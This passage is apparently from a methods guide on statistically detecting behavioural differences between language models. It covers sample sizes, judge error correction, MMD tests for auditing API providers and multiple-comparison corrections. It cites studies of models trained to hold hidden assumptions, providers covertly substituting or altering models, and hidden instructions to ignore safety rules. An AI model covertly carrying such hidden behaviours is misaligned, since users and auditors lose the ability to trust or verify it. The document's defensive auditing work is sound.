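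The rule that six instances against none reach the 5% level must also be applied to prompts, not outputs, when the claim is about prompts in general. Six instances from a single prompt are evidence of a difference on that prompt, but little evidence of one on other prompts. To support the general claim at the 5% level, six prompts must show the behaviour more often in one group, and none more often in the other.

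### When to add prompts and when to add repeats

Repeats reduce only the second term in the variance formula, while new prompts reduce both. For a fixed number of outputs, taking one output from each of many prompts gives the smallest error. Suppose the rates of two models are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. With 200 prompts and one output each, the smallest average difference detectable at 80% power is 12.8 percentage points. Ten outputs per prompt, or 2,000 in total, lower this to 6.8 points, and unlimited repeats lower it to 5.7. With 2,000 different prompts and one output each, it is 4.0 points.

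Sampling each prompt repeatedly makes sense when prompts are scarce, as they are on a fixed test or when an expert has to write each one. It can help a lot when most of the variation comes from decoding. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared models on many tests and found that decoding usually added more variation to the paired difference than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models has to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to reach the 5% significance level. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

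Wang's data all concern whether answers are correct, and models trained on similar material tend to get the same questions wrong. A rare behaviour that only one model has may not follow the same pattern. Temperature also affects which source of variation is larger. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, decoding variation was larger at a temperature of 0.8, and variation between questions was larger at 0.2.

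A researcher who cares only about a fixed set of prompts, such as the twenty that a product sends every day, can ignore $\omega^2$ and rely on repeats. In other cases, a small pilot with a few repeats per prompt is useful, because a researcher with only one output per prompt can't separate variation between prompts from variation between repeats of the same prompt.

### Behaviours that need a trigger

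A *trigger* is a feature of a prompt that brings out a behaviour. For example, a model may give odd advice only when the user mentions a medicine. The overall rate of the behaviour is then the share of prompts that contain the trigger multiplied by the rate on those prompts. If 1% of prompts mention a medicine and the model gives odd advice in 20% of its outputs to them, the overall rate is 0.2%.

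When the other group lacks the behaviour, confirming a behaviour with that rate takes about 3,950 outputs per group, each from a new prompt. If every prompt contained the trigger, about 40 would be enough.

Repeating prompts is especially wasteful when the trigger is rare. A sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no trigger at all, in which case no number of repeats can reveal the behaviour. With 1,000 outputs, the chance of seeing at least one instance is 59% if they come from ten repeats of each of 100 prompts, and 86% if they come from 1,000 different prompts. A rare trigger also creates the correlation that the design effect measures, with $\rho$ close to the rate on triggering prompts, here 0.2.

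Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, ran into this problem with a version of Google's Gemma 2 model that other researchers had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. They sent 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, to the trained model and the original, then used two automated methods to find differences between the answers. Both methods correctly showed that the trained model wrote shorter and more repetitive answers, but neither detected the assumption about gender.

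The training had worked, since the model assumed the user was female when the researchers asked it what to wear to a wedding. But a language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to bring out this assumption, because most requests have nothing to do with the user's gender. The researchers drew 200 more responses from each model to each of those 57 prompts. Fewer than 7% of either model's responses assumed a female user, and the two models did not differ significantly. If the behaviour occurred only on those prompts, the original sample would have contained about four instances at most. A further trial with the 513 most suitable of nearly 20,000 prompts showed no significant difference either.

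So a rare trigger explains only part of the failure. Even on prompts that seemed suitable, the trained model usually didn't make the assumption. It did so in 30% of its responses to one request for safety tips for a Morocco guidebook, but far less often on most of the other prompts. The original model made the same assumption about as often, which left little difference to find. Adding questions like the one about the wedding would have helped, whereas more WildChat prompts probably would not have helped much. Kempf and colleagues suggest choosing prompts for the behaviour of interest, but that requires some idea of what the behaviour is. A rate measured on chosen prompts also has to be multiplied by their share of ordinary use to estimate how often users would see the behaviour.

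### What a judge's mistakes cost

The judge in that experiment was unreliable too. Two travel articles both advised modest dress, "especially for women", but the judge marked only one as assuming a female reader. Two judges also disagreed about which model made that assumption more often on English prompts.

The *sensitivity* of a judge is the share of outputs with the behaviour that it catches. Its *false positive rate* is the share of outputs without the behaviour that it flags anyway. If the true rate is $p$, the rate that the judge reports is

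$$\text{observed rate} = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p) \times \text{false positive rate}$$

Suppose the true rates are 1% in one group and zero in the other, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate. The observed rate is then 0.9% + 1.98% = 2.88% in the first group and 2% in the second. More than two thirds of the outputs the judge flags in the first group are mistakes. The gap shrinks only a little, from 1 to 0.88 percentage points, but it is harder to detect because both groups' counts now vary by chance.

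| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Observed rates | Outputs per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1% and 0% | 790 |
| 90% | 0% | 0.9% and 0% | 880 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.0% and 0.1% | 1,100 |
| 100% | 2% | 2.98% and 2% | 4,000 |
| 90% | 2% | 2.88% and 2% | 4,800 |

If the judge misses a tenth of the instances, the required sample grows by about a tenth, but if it wrongly flags 2% of ordinary outputs, the sample must be five times as large. False positives increase the sample even more when the behaviour is rarer, because they stay just as common while true instances become fewer. Distinguishing a true rate of 0.1% from zero takes about 7,900 outputs per group with a perfect judge and about 406,000 with one that makes both errors at these rates. For rare behaviours, a researcher should therefore prefer a strict judge that misses some instances to a lenient one that catches them all.

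Asking the same judge to rate an item again adds little information, because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to these repeated ratings. On a test called VerifyBench, ten ratings of one item by the same judge were correlated at 0.50 to 0.93, so they counted as only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

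### Correcting the judge with hand labels

If people label some of the outputs by hand, a researcher can estimate both of the judge's error rates and reverse the formula:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false positive rate}}$$

In the example, this gives (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 1%, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty from the hand labels. In its simulations of a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 30% false positive rate, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected ones almost never did.

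The correction gives a fair estimate of the rate, but it doesn't recover the lost statistical power, and it requires many labels when the behaviour is rare. With 200 hand-labelled outputs that lack the behaviour, the standard error of a 2% false positive rate is about 1 percentage point, as large as the rate the researcher wants to measure. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labelling effort, the researcher in this example would label about 15 outputs without the behaviour for each one with it.

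They also worked out when a fixed number of hand labels is better used to measure the rate directly. By their condition, the judge in this example beats direct hand labelling only if the true rate is above about 2.9%, even if the judge can read unlimited outputs. Other methods combine the judge's labels with the hand labels and give a worse judge less weight. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reports that even a mediocre judge can then make some human reviews unnecessary, though the researcher will end up with too few reviews if a pilot makes the judge look better than it is.

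### When the judge errs more on one model

If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, they reduce the test's power but do not create differences, because equal true rates still produce equal observed rates. Unequal error rates are more serious because they can create a false difference. Suppose neither model shows the behaviour, but the judge has a false positive rate of 2% on one and 3% on the other, perhaps because the second writes longer texts with more to misread. With 4,800 outputs per group, the difference would be statistically significant 88% of the time, and drawing more outputs would raise that percentage.

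*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case where this reversed the result. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, and its raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The correction divides by the judge's sensitivity minus its false positive rate, so when that difference is small, the correction magnifies any mismatch in the judge's error rates between the models.

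Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A method that gives a poor judge less weight got the direction right but estimated the lead at 15 points, which was three times too large. The judge was unusually bad. Its sensitivity minus its false positive rate was 0.09 on Gemma and 0.38 on Qwen, compared with 0.88 in the example above. A judge that only has to recognise whether a text is in French should do far better, but Fiedler still advises measuring the error rates on each model before using the same correction for them all.

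When a behaviour is rare, a person can instead read every output that the judge flags, without knowing which model wrote it. With 880 outputs per group, the example judge would flag about 25 in one group and 18 in the other. Reading those 43 texts removes the false positives from both groups and saves nearly 4,000 outputs per group, but it can't recover the instances that the judge missed. If the judge caught 90% of instances in one model and 45% in the other, equal rates would still look like a ratio of two to one, so the person also needs to read some of the outputs that the judge didn't flag.

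## Testing whether two groups differ at all

A *two-sample test* compares two groups of texts and gives a p-value for the hypothesis that both came from the same source. Unlike counting a behaviour, it does not require anyone to name the difference or label each output. With a few hundred short outputs, such a test can often detect that a company has altered a model, but it needs far more when only a small share of the outputs has changed.

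### Similarity within and between groups

Many of these tests use the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues set out in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012). The calculation starts with a *kernel*, a function that gives any two texts a similarity score. If both groups come from the same source, a text should be about as similar to the texts in the other group as to those in its own. If the sources differ, texts from the same group should be more alike. The squared MMD measures this gap:

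$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

The first term is the average similarity between two texts from group X, the second is the average between two texts from group Y, and the third is the average between a text from X and a text from Y.

For example, a simple kernel could score a pair of outputs 1 if they agree, meaning both or neither answer for the reader, and 0 otherwise. Among the 500 "agreeable" outputs, 84.9% of pairs agree. All pairs of "conservative" outputs agree, since none of them answers for the reader, and 91.8% of mixed pairs agree. The squared MMD is 0.849 + 1 − 2 × 0.918, or about 0.013. With this kernel, it is always about twice the square of the difference between the two groups' rates of answering for the reader.

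Outputs from two identical sources would still differ somewhat by chance, so the researcher needs to know how large a gap to expect. To estimate this with a *permutation test*, the researcher pools all the outputs, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the MMD, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an MMD at least as large as the original one. If the outputs come from several prompts, the researcher splits each prompt's outputs separately. Fisher's exact test does the same thing for counts of one behaviour, but the permutation test works with any similarity score.

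### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this method to language models. Many companies sell access to the same freely available models, such as Meta's Llama, and some alter them without telling customers. They may *quantize* a model (store its numbers at lower precision to save memory) or *watermark* it (adjust its choice of tokens slightly so that its texts can be recognised later). Customers see only the outputs, but they can compare them with outputs from the original model.

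Gao and colleagues used the *Hamming kernel*, which counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. "The doctor ate oatmeal" and "The doctor ate toast" match in three of four positions. The kernel ignores meaning, and adding one word at the start of a text can remove every later match by shifting the tokens out of position. Other kernels can in principle detect any difference, given enough outputs. One of these scores 1 only for identical texts, but a small sample of long outputs may contain no two identical texts. Another compares every sequence of tokens that two texts share, which takes much longer to compute. In small samples, the Hamming kernel detected most alterations better than either of these.

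In their simulations, each group had 250 outputs, an average of 10 for each of 25 prompts. The prompts asked the model to continue a snippet from Wikipedia, and each output had at most 50 tokens. The median power was 77.4% across several kinds of quantization and watermarking, but power varied widely between individual alterations. The test always detected a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, but it detected the 8-bit version only 8% of the time, barely above its false alarm rate.

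They then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each run by one of nine companies and serving one of four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11 as different from Meta's originals, and each test cost less than a dollar.

Later researchers have mostly compared something less variable than raw text. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, run the original model on their own machine and draw 100 outputs from it for each prompt. They score every output by how unexpected its tokens are to the original model, then find where the provider's single output ranks among the 100. If the provider is running the same model, these ranks are spread evenly. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses single-token answers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, ignore the text and record which of several equivalent tools a model picks for a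 task, such as one of three calendar programs. With 50 choices in each of 20 situations, they distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 models.

### Why rare differences need so many outputs

The alterations that Gao and colleagues simulated affect the token probabilities in every output. A rare behaviour changes only a few outputs. Suppose source Q is the same as source P except in a share $\varepsilon$ of its outputs, which come from some other distribution R:

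$$Q = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon R$$

For the persona that answered for the reader, R would be the outputs that did so, and $\varepsilon$ would be 8.2%.

Each kernel corresponds to a list of features. For the Hamming kernel, the features record which token appears at each position. The squared MMD is the squared distance between the average features of the two sources. Writing $\mu$ for these averages,

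$$\mu_Q - \mu_P = \varepsilon(\mu_R - \mu_P) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,R)$$

If 1% of outputs differ, the squared MMD is therefore 10,000 times smaller than if all of them did.

The random error in the estimate comes from ordinary variation among all the outputs, so it does not shrink with $\varepsilon$. Gretton and colleagues showed that when the two sources are equal, this error falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of outputs per group. To keep the signal above the error, $N$ must grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Detecting a named behaviour that the other group lacks requires $N$ to grow only as $1/\varepsilon$.

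The table assumes that 250 outputs per group are just enough to detect a source that has changed completely.

| Share of outputs that differ | Squared MMD relative to a complete change | Outputs per group for the MMD test | Outputs per group for counting a named behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/100 | 25,000 | 79 |
| 1% | 1/10,000 | 2.5 million | 790 |
| 0.1% | 1/1,000,000 | 250 million | 7,900 |

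The MMD figures depend on how different the changed outputs are. If the changed outputs were so unusual that 25 outputs were enough to detect a change in all of them, the test would need 250,000 when only 1% had changed. If the changed outputs differed from the others only by a phrase such as "you believe that", the Hamming kernel would hardly distinguish them, and the test would need many more.

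Counting needs fewer outputs because it ignores variation unrelated to the behaviour. The simple kernel that checks only whether an output answers for the reader has the same advantage. When the behaviour is rare, nearly all outputs lack it, so the random error shrinks along with the rate and the required sample size grows only as $1/\varepsilon$. A general kernel also picks up every other difference in wording, which makes the rare behaviour harder to detect.

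Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) proved a more general version of this result in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* They considered a provider that secretly sends a share $\varepsilon$ of requests to a cheaper model. If the cheaper model often produces outputs that the advertised one almost never would, an auditor can count those outputs, and the number of requests needed grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$. If the two models' outputs overlap too much for that, the number needed grows at least as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for every possible test, so a better kernel cannot improve on that rate.

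### Experiments with partial substitution

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider can escape detection by quantizing a model or by randomly switching to another one on some requests. They concluded that statistical tests on text outputs need many requests and still miss subtle substitutions. The $\varepsilon^2$ rule helps explain why partial substitution is hard to detect. If a provider replaces 20% of the outputs, the squared MMD is only 4% of what it would be if the provider replaced all of them.

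Zhu and colleagues simulated partial substitution with 100 outputs from the provider per test. They averaged the power over all substitution shares from 0% to 100%, so a test would score 1 if it detected every share and about 0.05 if it detected none.

| Change to the model | MMD test | Rank test |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules | 0.75 to 0.82 | 0.86 to 0.90 |
| 4-bit version of Gemma 2 9B | 0.21 | 0.39 |
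| 8-bit version of Gemma 2 9B | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Both tests detected the hidden instructions even when the instructions applied to a minority of requests, because they changed the outputs so much. Neither test detected the 8-bit version. The high scores in the top row are averages over all shares of requests, so they don't show that either test would detect a behaviour that affects 1% of requests or less.

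Tests that count unusual outputs do better at low shares. *API-TAIL* (2026) takes one output per prompt and counts those that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write. Zhang and colleagues ask models for random numbers and strings, because each model's answers are skewed in their own way. In one analysis, they measured how many requests it took for a partly substituted service to look more suspicious than an honest one 95% of the time. The typical number was about 8 at a share of 40%, 16 at 20%, 32 at 10% and 64 at 5%, doubling each time the share halved, as the $1/\varepsilon$ rule predicts. The version they recommend for real audits limits false alarms more strictly, and the number of requests it needs grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead. With 80 requests and a share of 30%, it had an average power of 85% on the four fifths of model pairs that were distinct enough to test.

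These methods are good at detecting a different model but may still miss a rare behaviour. Asking for random digits can show which model is answering, but not whether that model answers for the reader in 8% of its replies to questions about gender. An output that answers for the reader may consist of ordinary tokens, and a count of improbable texts would then miss it.

### What a positive result leaves open

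An MMD test of the two personas would very probably find a difference, but mostly because of common features, such as the words "traditional" and "roles" in the "conservative" outputs. A researcher who saw only the p-value would not learn about those words, let alone about the 41 outputs that answered for the reader. When two sources differ in several ways, the test gives a single positive result, and the most common difference can account for nearly all of it.

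Some differences that these tests detect are trivial. When Zhu and colleagues tested one provider's version of a Mistral model, the MMD test found a difference in every run, while the rank test found one in 19% of runs. The provider was leaving out the space at the start of each output, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test found a difference in 21% of runs.

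The cause may also lie outside the model. Providers often add their own instructions to a customer's request, and these change the text. When Wang and colleagues added such instructions to unaltered models, Gao and colleagues' test wrongly indicated a different model 67% of the time, and the rank test 53%. Wang and colleagues' own test, based on the choice of tools, did so 7% of the time. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao (2026) found that changed settings can also produce a positive result when the model is the same. These results are false alarms for an auditor who wants to know which model is running. But a developer comparing two prompts wants to measure the effect of the instructions, so a test that ignores it would be useless for that purpose.

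The size of the MMD doesn't measure how often a behaviour occurs, because it combines the share of outputs that changed with how much they changed. A large change in a few outputs and a slight change in all of them can give the same value. Zhang and colleagues can estimate the share only when they already have outputs from the substitute model. They count the outputs that look unusual for the advertised model, then correct the count as researchers correct a judge's labels, using how often each model produces such outputs. When the substitute is unknown, they can give only a lower limit on the share. Someone looking for an unnamed behaviour has no examples of it to calibrate with.

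A large MMD is also a poor guide to whether a difference matters. Gao and colleagues compared pairs of endpoints on a set of programming problems and found that MMD explained only 39% of the variation in the accuracy differences. In one pair with a large MMD, both endpoints failed almost every problem, one by writing faulty code and the other by writing nonsense.

The calculation can also help a reader choose which texts to read first. Subtracting a text's average similarity to one group from its average similarity to the other gives a score that Gretton and colleagues call the *witness function*. The texts with the most extreme scores are the most typical of whatever separates the groups, but someone still has to read them and work out what they have in common. If the behaviour is rare, the ordinary variation that keeps the test from detecting it also makes this ranking unreliable.

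### What a negative result does not exclude

No test can guarantee to detect every difference with a fixed number of outputs. Gretton and colleagues prove this with an example that is easy to adapt to language models. Suppose someone draws a million texts from a model and builds a program that returns one of them at random. The program can never write anything new, so it is very different from the model. But about 61% of the time, 1,000 outputs from the program will contain no repeats, and no test can then distinguish them from 1,000 outputs of the model.

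The Hamming kernel also misses some differences no matter how many outputs are sampled, because it compares only how often each token appears at each position. Suppose one model answers two questions with "yes, yes" half the time and "no, no" the other half, while another picks "yes" or "no" for each question independently at random. Both models say "yes" half the time at each position, so the MMD between them is zero, even though the second gives two different answers in half its outputs and the first never does.

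A negative result also applies only to the prompts tested, and a set of 25 can easily contain none that trigger a rare behaviour.

A negative MMD test on 500 outputs can at most show that the average features of the two sources are close. A behaviour that barely affects those features could still be common, so the test puts no upper limit on the rate of unnamed behaviours. A researcher who checks the same outputs for a named behaviour and finds no instances can put an upper limit on its rate.

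## What it costs to search for an unnamed difference

In the user study by Hedderich and colleagues, 54% of the people who compared the two groups of farming texts without help reported differences that did not exist. The researchers knew that only the crops differed, because they took both groups from the prompt about American harvests and changed the crops in one group to maize and beans. They did not use the texts about Kenyan harvests because those differed from the American ones in several ways. The researchers told participants that there might be no differences, but participants still described some, such as differences in hard work, machinery and farm size. Among participants who also saw the words that really differed, 43% reported false differences. With only about 24 people in each condition, the drop from 54% to 43% could be chance.

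These readers may not have been careless. If a feature, such as a mention of machinery, appears in half of all texts from both sources, there is an 11.5% chance that it appears in at least four more texts in one group of ten than in the other, say seven against three. A reader who tracks twenty independent features like this has a 91% chance of finding at least one gap that large. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 18% for seven against three, even though it looks like a difference.

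### Correcting for the number of candidates

Programs have the same problem on a larger scale. If a program tests $m$ independent candidates at significance level $\alpha$, and none of them is a real difference, the probability of at least one false detection is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^m$$

At the 5% level, the chance of at least one false detection, called the *family-wise error rate*, is 64% for 20 independent candidates with no real difference and 99.4% for 100. The expected number of false detections is at most $\alpha$ times the number of candidates with no real difference, so 1,000 such candidates can produce about 50 at the 5% level. Searches of text are usually much larger. A vocabulary of 1,000 distinct tokens contains nearly 500,000 pairs and about 166 million triples, and the pattern that exposed the "agreeable" persona was a triple.

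The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level $\alpha$ by the number of candidates $m$. Each test then has at most an $\alpha/m$ chance of a false detection, so the chance of at least one false detection across all $m$ tests is at most $\alpha$, whether or not the tests are independent.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* has a looser aim, which is to limit the *false discovery rate*, the average share of reported differences that are false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $i$-th with $i\alpha/m$. It then finds the last one that is within its limit, and reports that candidate and all those above it. Here are both methods applied to the same ten candidates at the 5% level:

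| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 4.1% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| 7 to 10 | above 10% | 0.5% | 3.5% to 5.0% |

Without a correction, six candidates would count as detections. Bonferroni keeps two and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps five. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the third candidate even though its p-value exceeds its own limit, because the fifth candidate's p-value is within its limit.

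The standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. The stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure works under any dependence (*A discrete modification of the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure*, 2016). It divides every limit by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$, which is 2.9 for ten candidates and 14.4 for a million. In the example, it would keep only the first candidate, one fewer than Bonferroni.

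Controlling the false discovery rate suits a search whose findings someone will check again, but a reported rare behaviour is usually more likely to be false than the overall rate suggests. Suppose a search of a million candidates reports 1,000 differences, of which about 50 are false. The most common patterns, with tiny p-values, are almost certainly real. Most of the false ones will be among the differences that only just passed the test, and rare behaviours usually only just pass too.

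When a difference is common, the sample size stays manageable even with a severe correction. Telling a rate of 50% from one of 60% takes 385 outputs per group if the difference is already named, and about 1,940 if it is one of a million candidates. Pope and colleagues give a similar calculation for a judge that tries to tell two models apart. If a hypothesis lets the judge rank a random output from one model above a random output from the other 62% of the time, confirming it alone takes 144 judged outputs, or 412 with a Bonferroni correction for 135 hypotheses. They call the larger figure pessimistic for their own work because they use Benjamini–Hochberg, whose limits loosen as more hypotheses pass. Testing each hypothesis separately adds more judgments than the correction does, because the judge has to read a new set of outputs each time. At 412 each, 135 hypotheses require more than 55,000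 judgments.

### The smallest count that can pass

A pattern that occurs only a few times can't produce a very small p-value, even if the difference is real. The lowest one-sided p-value that $k$ instances can reach, with all of them in one group, is about $2^{-k}$, as in the test of a named difference. For two groups of $n$ outputs, the exact value is

$$\frac{\binom{n}{k}}{\binom{2n}{k}}$$

*Identifying statistically significant combinatorial markers for survival analysis* gives the same formula for groups of unequal size.

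With a million candidates, the Bonferroni threshold is 5 in 100 million. A pattern must occur at least 25 times to meet it, because 24 occurrences give a p-value of about 6 in 100 million and 25 give about 3. A two-sided test requires 26. If the pattern appears in 1% of outputs, a group needs 2,500 outputs to contain 25 instances on average, and about 2,900 to contain at least 25 in 80% of experiments. If somebody had named the behaviour and its direction in advance, about 670 outputs would be enough.

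Doubling the number of candidates adds only one to the number of occurrences required. The 166 million triples from a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens would require 32 occurrences. *Significant subgraph mining for neural network inference with multiple comparisons correction* considers about 10<sup>14</sup> possible patterns of connection among seven nodes, and warns that a Bonferroni correction for all of them would make real differences almost impossible to detect. By the formula, that many patterns would require 51 occurrences. A study with 40 recordings could not reach that number, but someone who can generate thousands of outputs often could.

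As with smaller counts, a claim about prompts in general requires the 25 instances to come from 25 different prompts.

### Leaving out patterns that could never pass

In 1990 the statistician R. E. Tarone pointed out that this minimum p-value also allows a less severe correction. A pattern too rare to reach the threshold can't cause a false detection. *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction* (2014) explains that such *untestable* patterns don't raise the family-wise error rate, so a researcher can leave them out when counting candidates. The researcher can identify them without comparing the two groups, because the minimum depends only on how often the pattern occurs in both groups together.

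However, leaving patterns out raises the threshold, and a higher threshold makes more patterns testable. *Statistically Significant Pattern Mining with Ordinal Utility* (2020) writes the solution as the largest threshold $\sigma$ for which

$$\sigma \times (\text{number of patterns that can reach } \sigma) \le \alpha$$

Suppose that 5,000 of the million candidates occur at least 17 times. Dividing 5% by 5,000 gives a threshold of 1 in 100,000. A pattern that occurs 17 times can reach a p-value of 1 in 131,000, which passes, but one that occurs 16 times can only reach 1 in 66,000. So all 5,000 patterns can pass and no others can, and the number of occurrences a pattern needs falls from 25 to 17.

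Tarone's method often greatly reduces the multiple-testing correction for text, because most word combinations are rare. The reduction shrinks as the sample grows, since more patterns then reach the required count. The method therefore helps most when the sample is small, but it still can't detect a behaviour that appears only three or four times.

The Bonferroni and Tarone methods also treat overlapping patterns as separate. Every output that contains "You", "you" and "believe" also contains "you" and "believe", so the two patterns tend to pass or fail the test together. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (Llinares López, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2015) accounts for this with a method by Westfall and Young. The method shuffles the group labels, recalculates the p-value of every pattern and records the smallest. After 1,000 to 10,000 shuffles, the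 threshold is the value that only 5% of these minimums fall below. Heavily overlapping patterns then lower the threshold less than the same number of separate patterns would. A simple program would be slow, because it would have to repeat the whole search for each shuffle.

### The persona example at three group sizes

The "agreeable" persona answered for the reader 8.2% of the time. The table uses this rate to show how the number of outputs limits a search, under the assumption that the other persona never answers for the reader.

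| Outputs per group | Likely count | One-sided p-value | Passes if named in advance | Passes among a million candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 or 1 | 50% at best | No | No |
| 100 | 8 | 0.34% | Yes | No |
| 500 | 41 | 2 in 10 trillion | Yes | Yes |

With ten outputs per group, this behaviour may not appear at all. With 100, eight instances in one group and none in the other would convince someone who had named the behaviour beforehand. The same split would be much weaker evidence if a program found it by searching. If a million patterns with no real difference between the groups each occurred eight times, about 3,400 would appear only in the "agreeable" group by chance, and another 3,400 only in the "conservative" group. Counts alone would not distinguish the real pattern from these.

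At 500 outputs per group, the pattern passes easily, even after correcting for all 166 million triples. With about 350 per group, it would have had an 80% chance of passing a correction for a million candidates, so 500 was a reasonable number for a search.

### Searching one part and testing the other

These corrections require knowing the number of candidates. A program that compares word counts can record how many it tried, but nobody can say how many differences a person considered while reading, or how many a language model might have mentioned if the texts had been different. Correcting for only the one difference the reader wrote down would be far too lenient.

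The usual remedy is to split the outputs into two parts. The reader searches the first part freely, writes down a few hypotheses, and uses the second part only to test them. Because the hypotheses did not come from the second part, the correction for multiple comparisons has to cover only the ones tested, however many ideas the reader considered.

Kempf and colleagues searched responses to 1,000 prompts for differences and checked them on 500 others. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, one hypothesis was that it gave more harmful advice than the original model. The judge found this difference in only 17 of the 500 pairs of responses (3.4%), but in all 17 it rated the trained model's advice as more harmful. If the two models were equally likely to give such advice, that would happen about once in 131,000 times, so the result would survive a correction for about 6,500 hypotheses.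 They also report how often the judge accepts a hypothesis on the responses that suggested it, but they treat this only as a consistency check, which a chance pattern would also pass.

Splitting the outputs requires more of them, because one part must contain enough instances to notice a pattern and the other enough to test it. Suppose a reader notices a pattern after seeing it three times, and tests ten hypotheses. With a Bonferroni correction, each test needs eight instances in one group against none in the other. The table compares this with the alternatives, for an overall success rate of about 80% and a difference with a stated direction.

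| How the researcher reaches the difference | Instances needed | Outputs per group at a rate of 8.2% | Outputs per group at a rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names it in advance | 5 | 82 | 670 |
| Searches one part, tests ten hypotheses on the other | 3, then 8 | 210 | 1,700 |
| Tests a million candidates on all outputs | 25 | 350 | 2,900 |

Searching and then testing takes about two and a half times as many outputs as testing a named difference, but fewer than correcting for a million candidates. The method depends on the reader recognising a pattern from three instances, which a program that only counts words can't do. Of the patterns that occur three times and reflect no real difference, one in eight will appear only in the first group. The reader has to pick out "answers for the reader" from among them by its meaning. If the reader misses it, the second part won't test it, since the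 second part tests only what the first part suggested.

Unlike a medical researcher with a fixed set of patients, someone studying a language model can generate the test outputs after the search. They can choose prompts that suit the hypothesis and use the observed rate to decide how many outputs to draw. That rate is likely to be too high, because people are more likely to notice a pattern when chance has exaggerated the difference between groups. If a pattern appears in three of 100 outputs, the 95% Wilson interval for its rate runs from 1.0% to 8.5%. Planning for the observed 3% would require about 225 test outputs per group, while planning for the lower end of the interval would require about 650.

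The test part can also be used only once. If a hypothesis fails and the reader rewords it after looking at the test outputs, the new version needs another fresh set, because those outputs helped to suggest it.

### Why the split has to be by prompt

Splitting the outputs at random can make a difference on one prompt look general. Suppose a researcher sends 100 prompts to two models ten times each. One prompt asks for a wedding speech, and the first model always mentions a garden while the second never does. If the researcher divides each prompt's outputs evenly between a search part and a test part, the search part contains five garden speeches from the first model and none from the second. The researcher hypothesizes that the first model mentions gardens more often. The test part also contains five garden speeches from the first model and none from the second, which is enough to pass a one-sided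 test at the 5% level. The difference is real, but it has been shown for only one prompt in a hundred. If all the wedding speeches had gone into the search part, the hypothesis would have failed the test unless the first model also mentioned gardens elsewhere.

Pope and colleagues had good reason to split by prompt. They drew 20 to 100 responses to each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so a random split of the responses would have put nearly every question in both parts.

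This kind of split needs many prompts when a behaviour has a rare trigger. If 1% of prompts contain the trigger and the researcher splits 100 prompts into two sets of 50, the chance that both sets include one is only 16%. With 1,000 prompts split in half, the chance is 99%, which is another reason to prefer new prompts to repeats.

The persona experiment could not have used such a split, because all 500 outputs for each persona came from one prompt.

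### Comparing a model with itself

Corrections and splits can fail if outputs are less independent than they seem, or if a judge favours whichever group comes first in its instructions. A direct check is to run the whole procedure on two groups drawn from the same model with the same prompts, where any systematic difference it reports is false. The farming texts were close to such a control for human readers, since only the crops had been changed.

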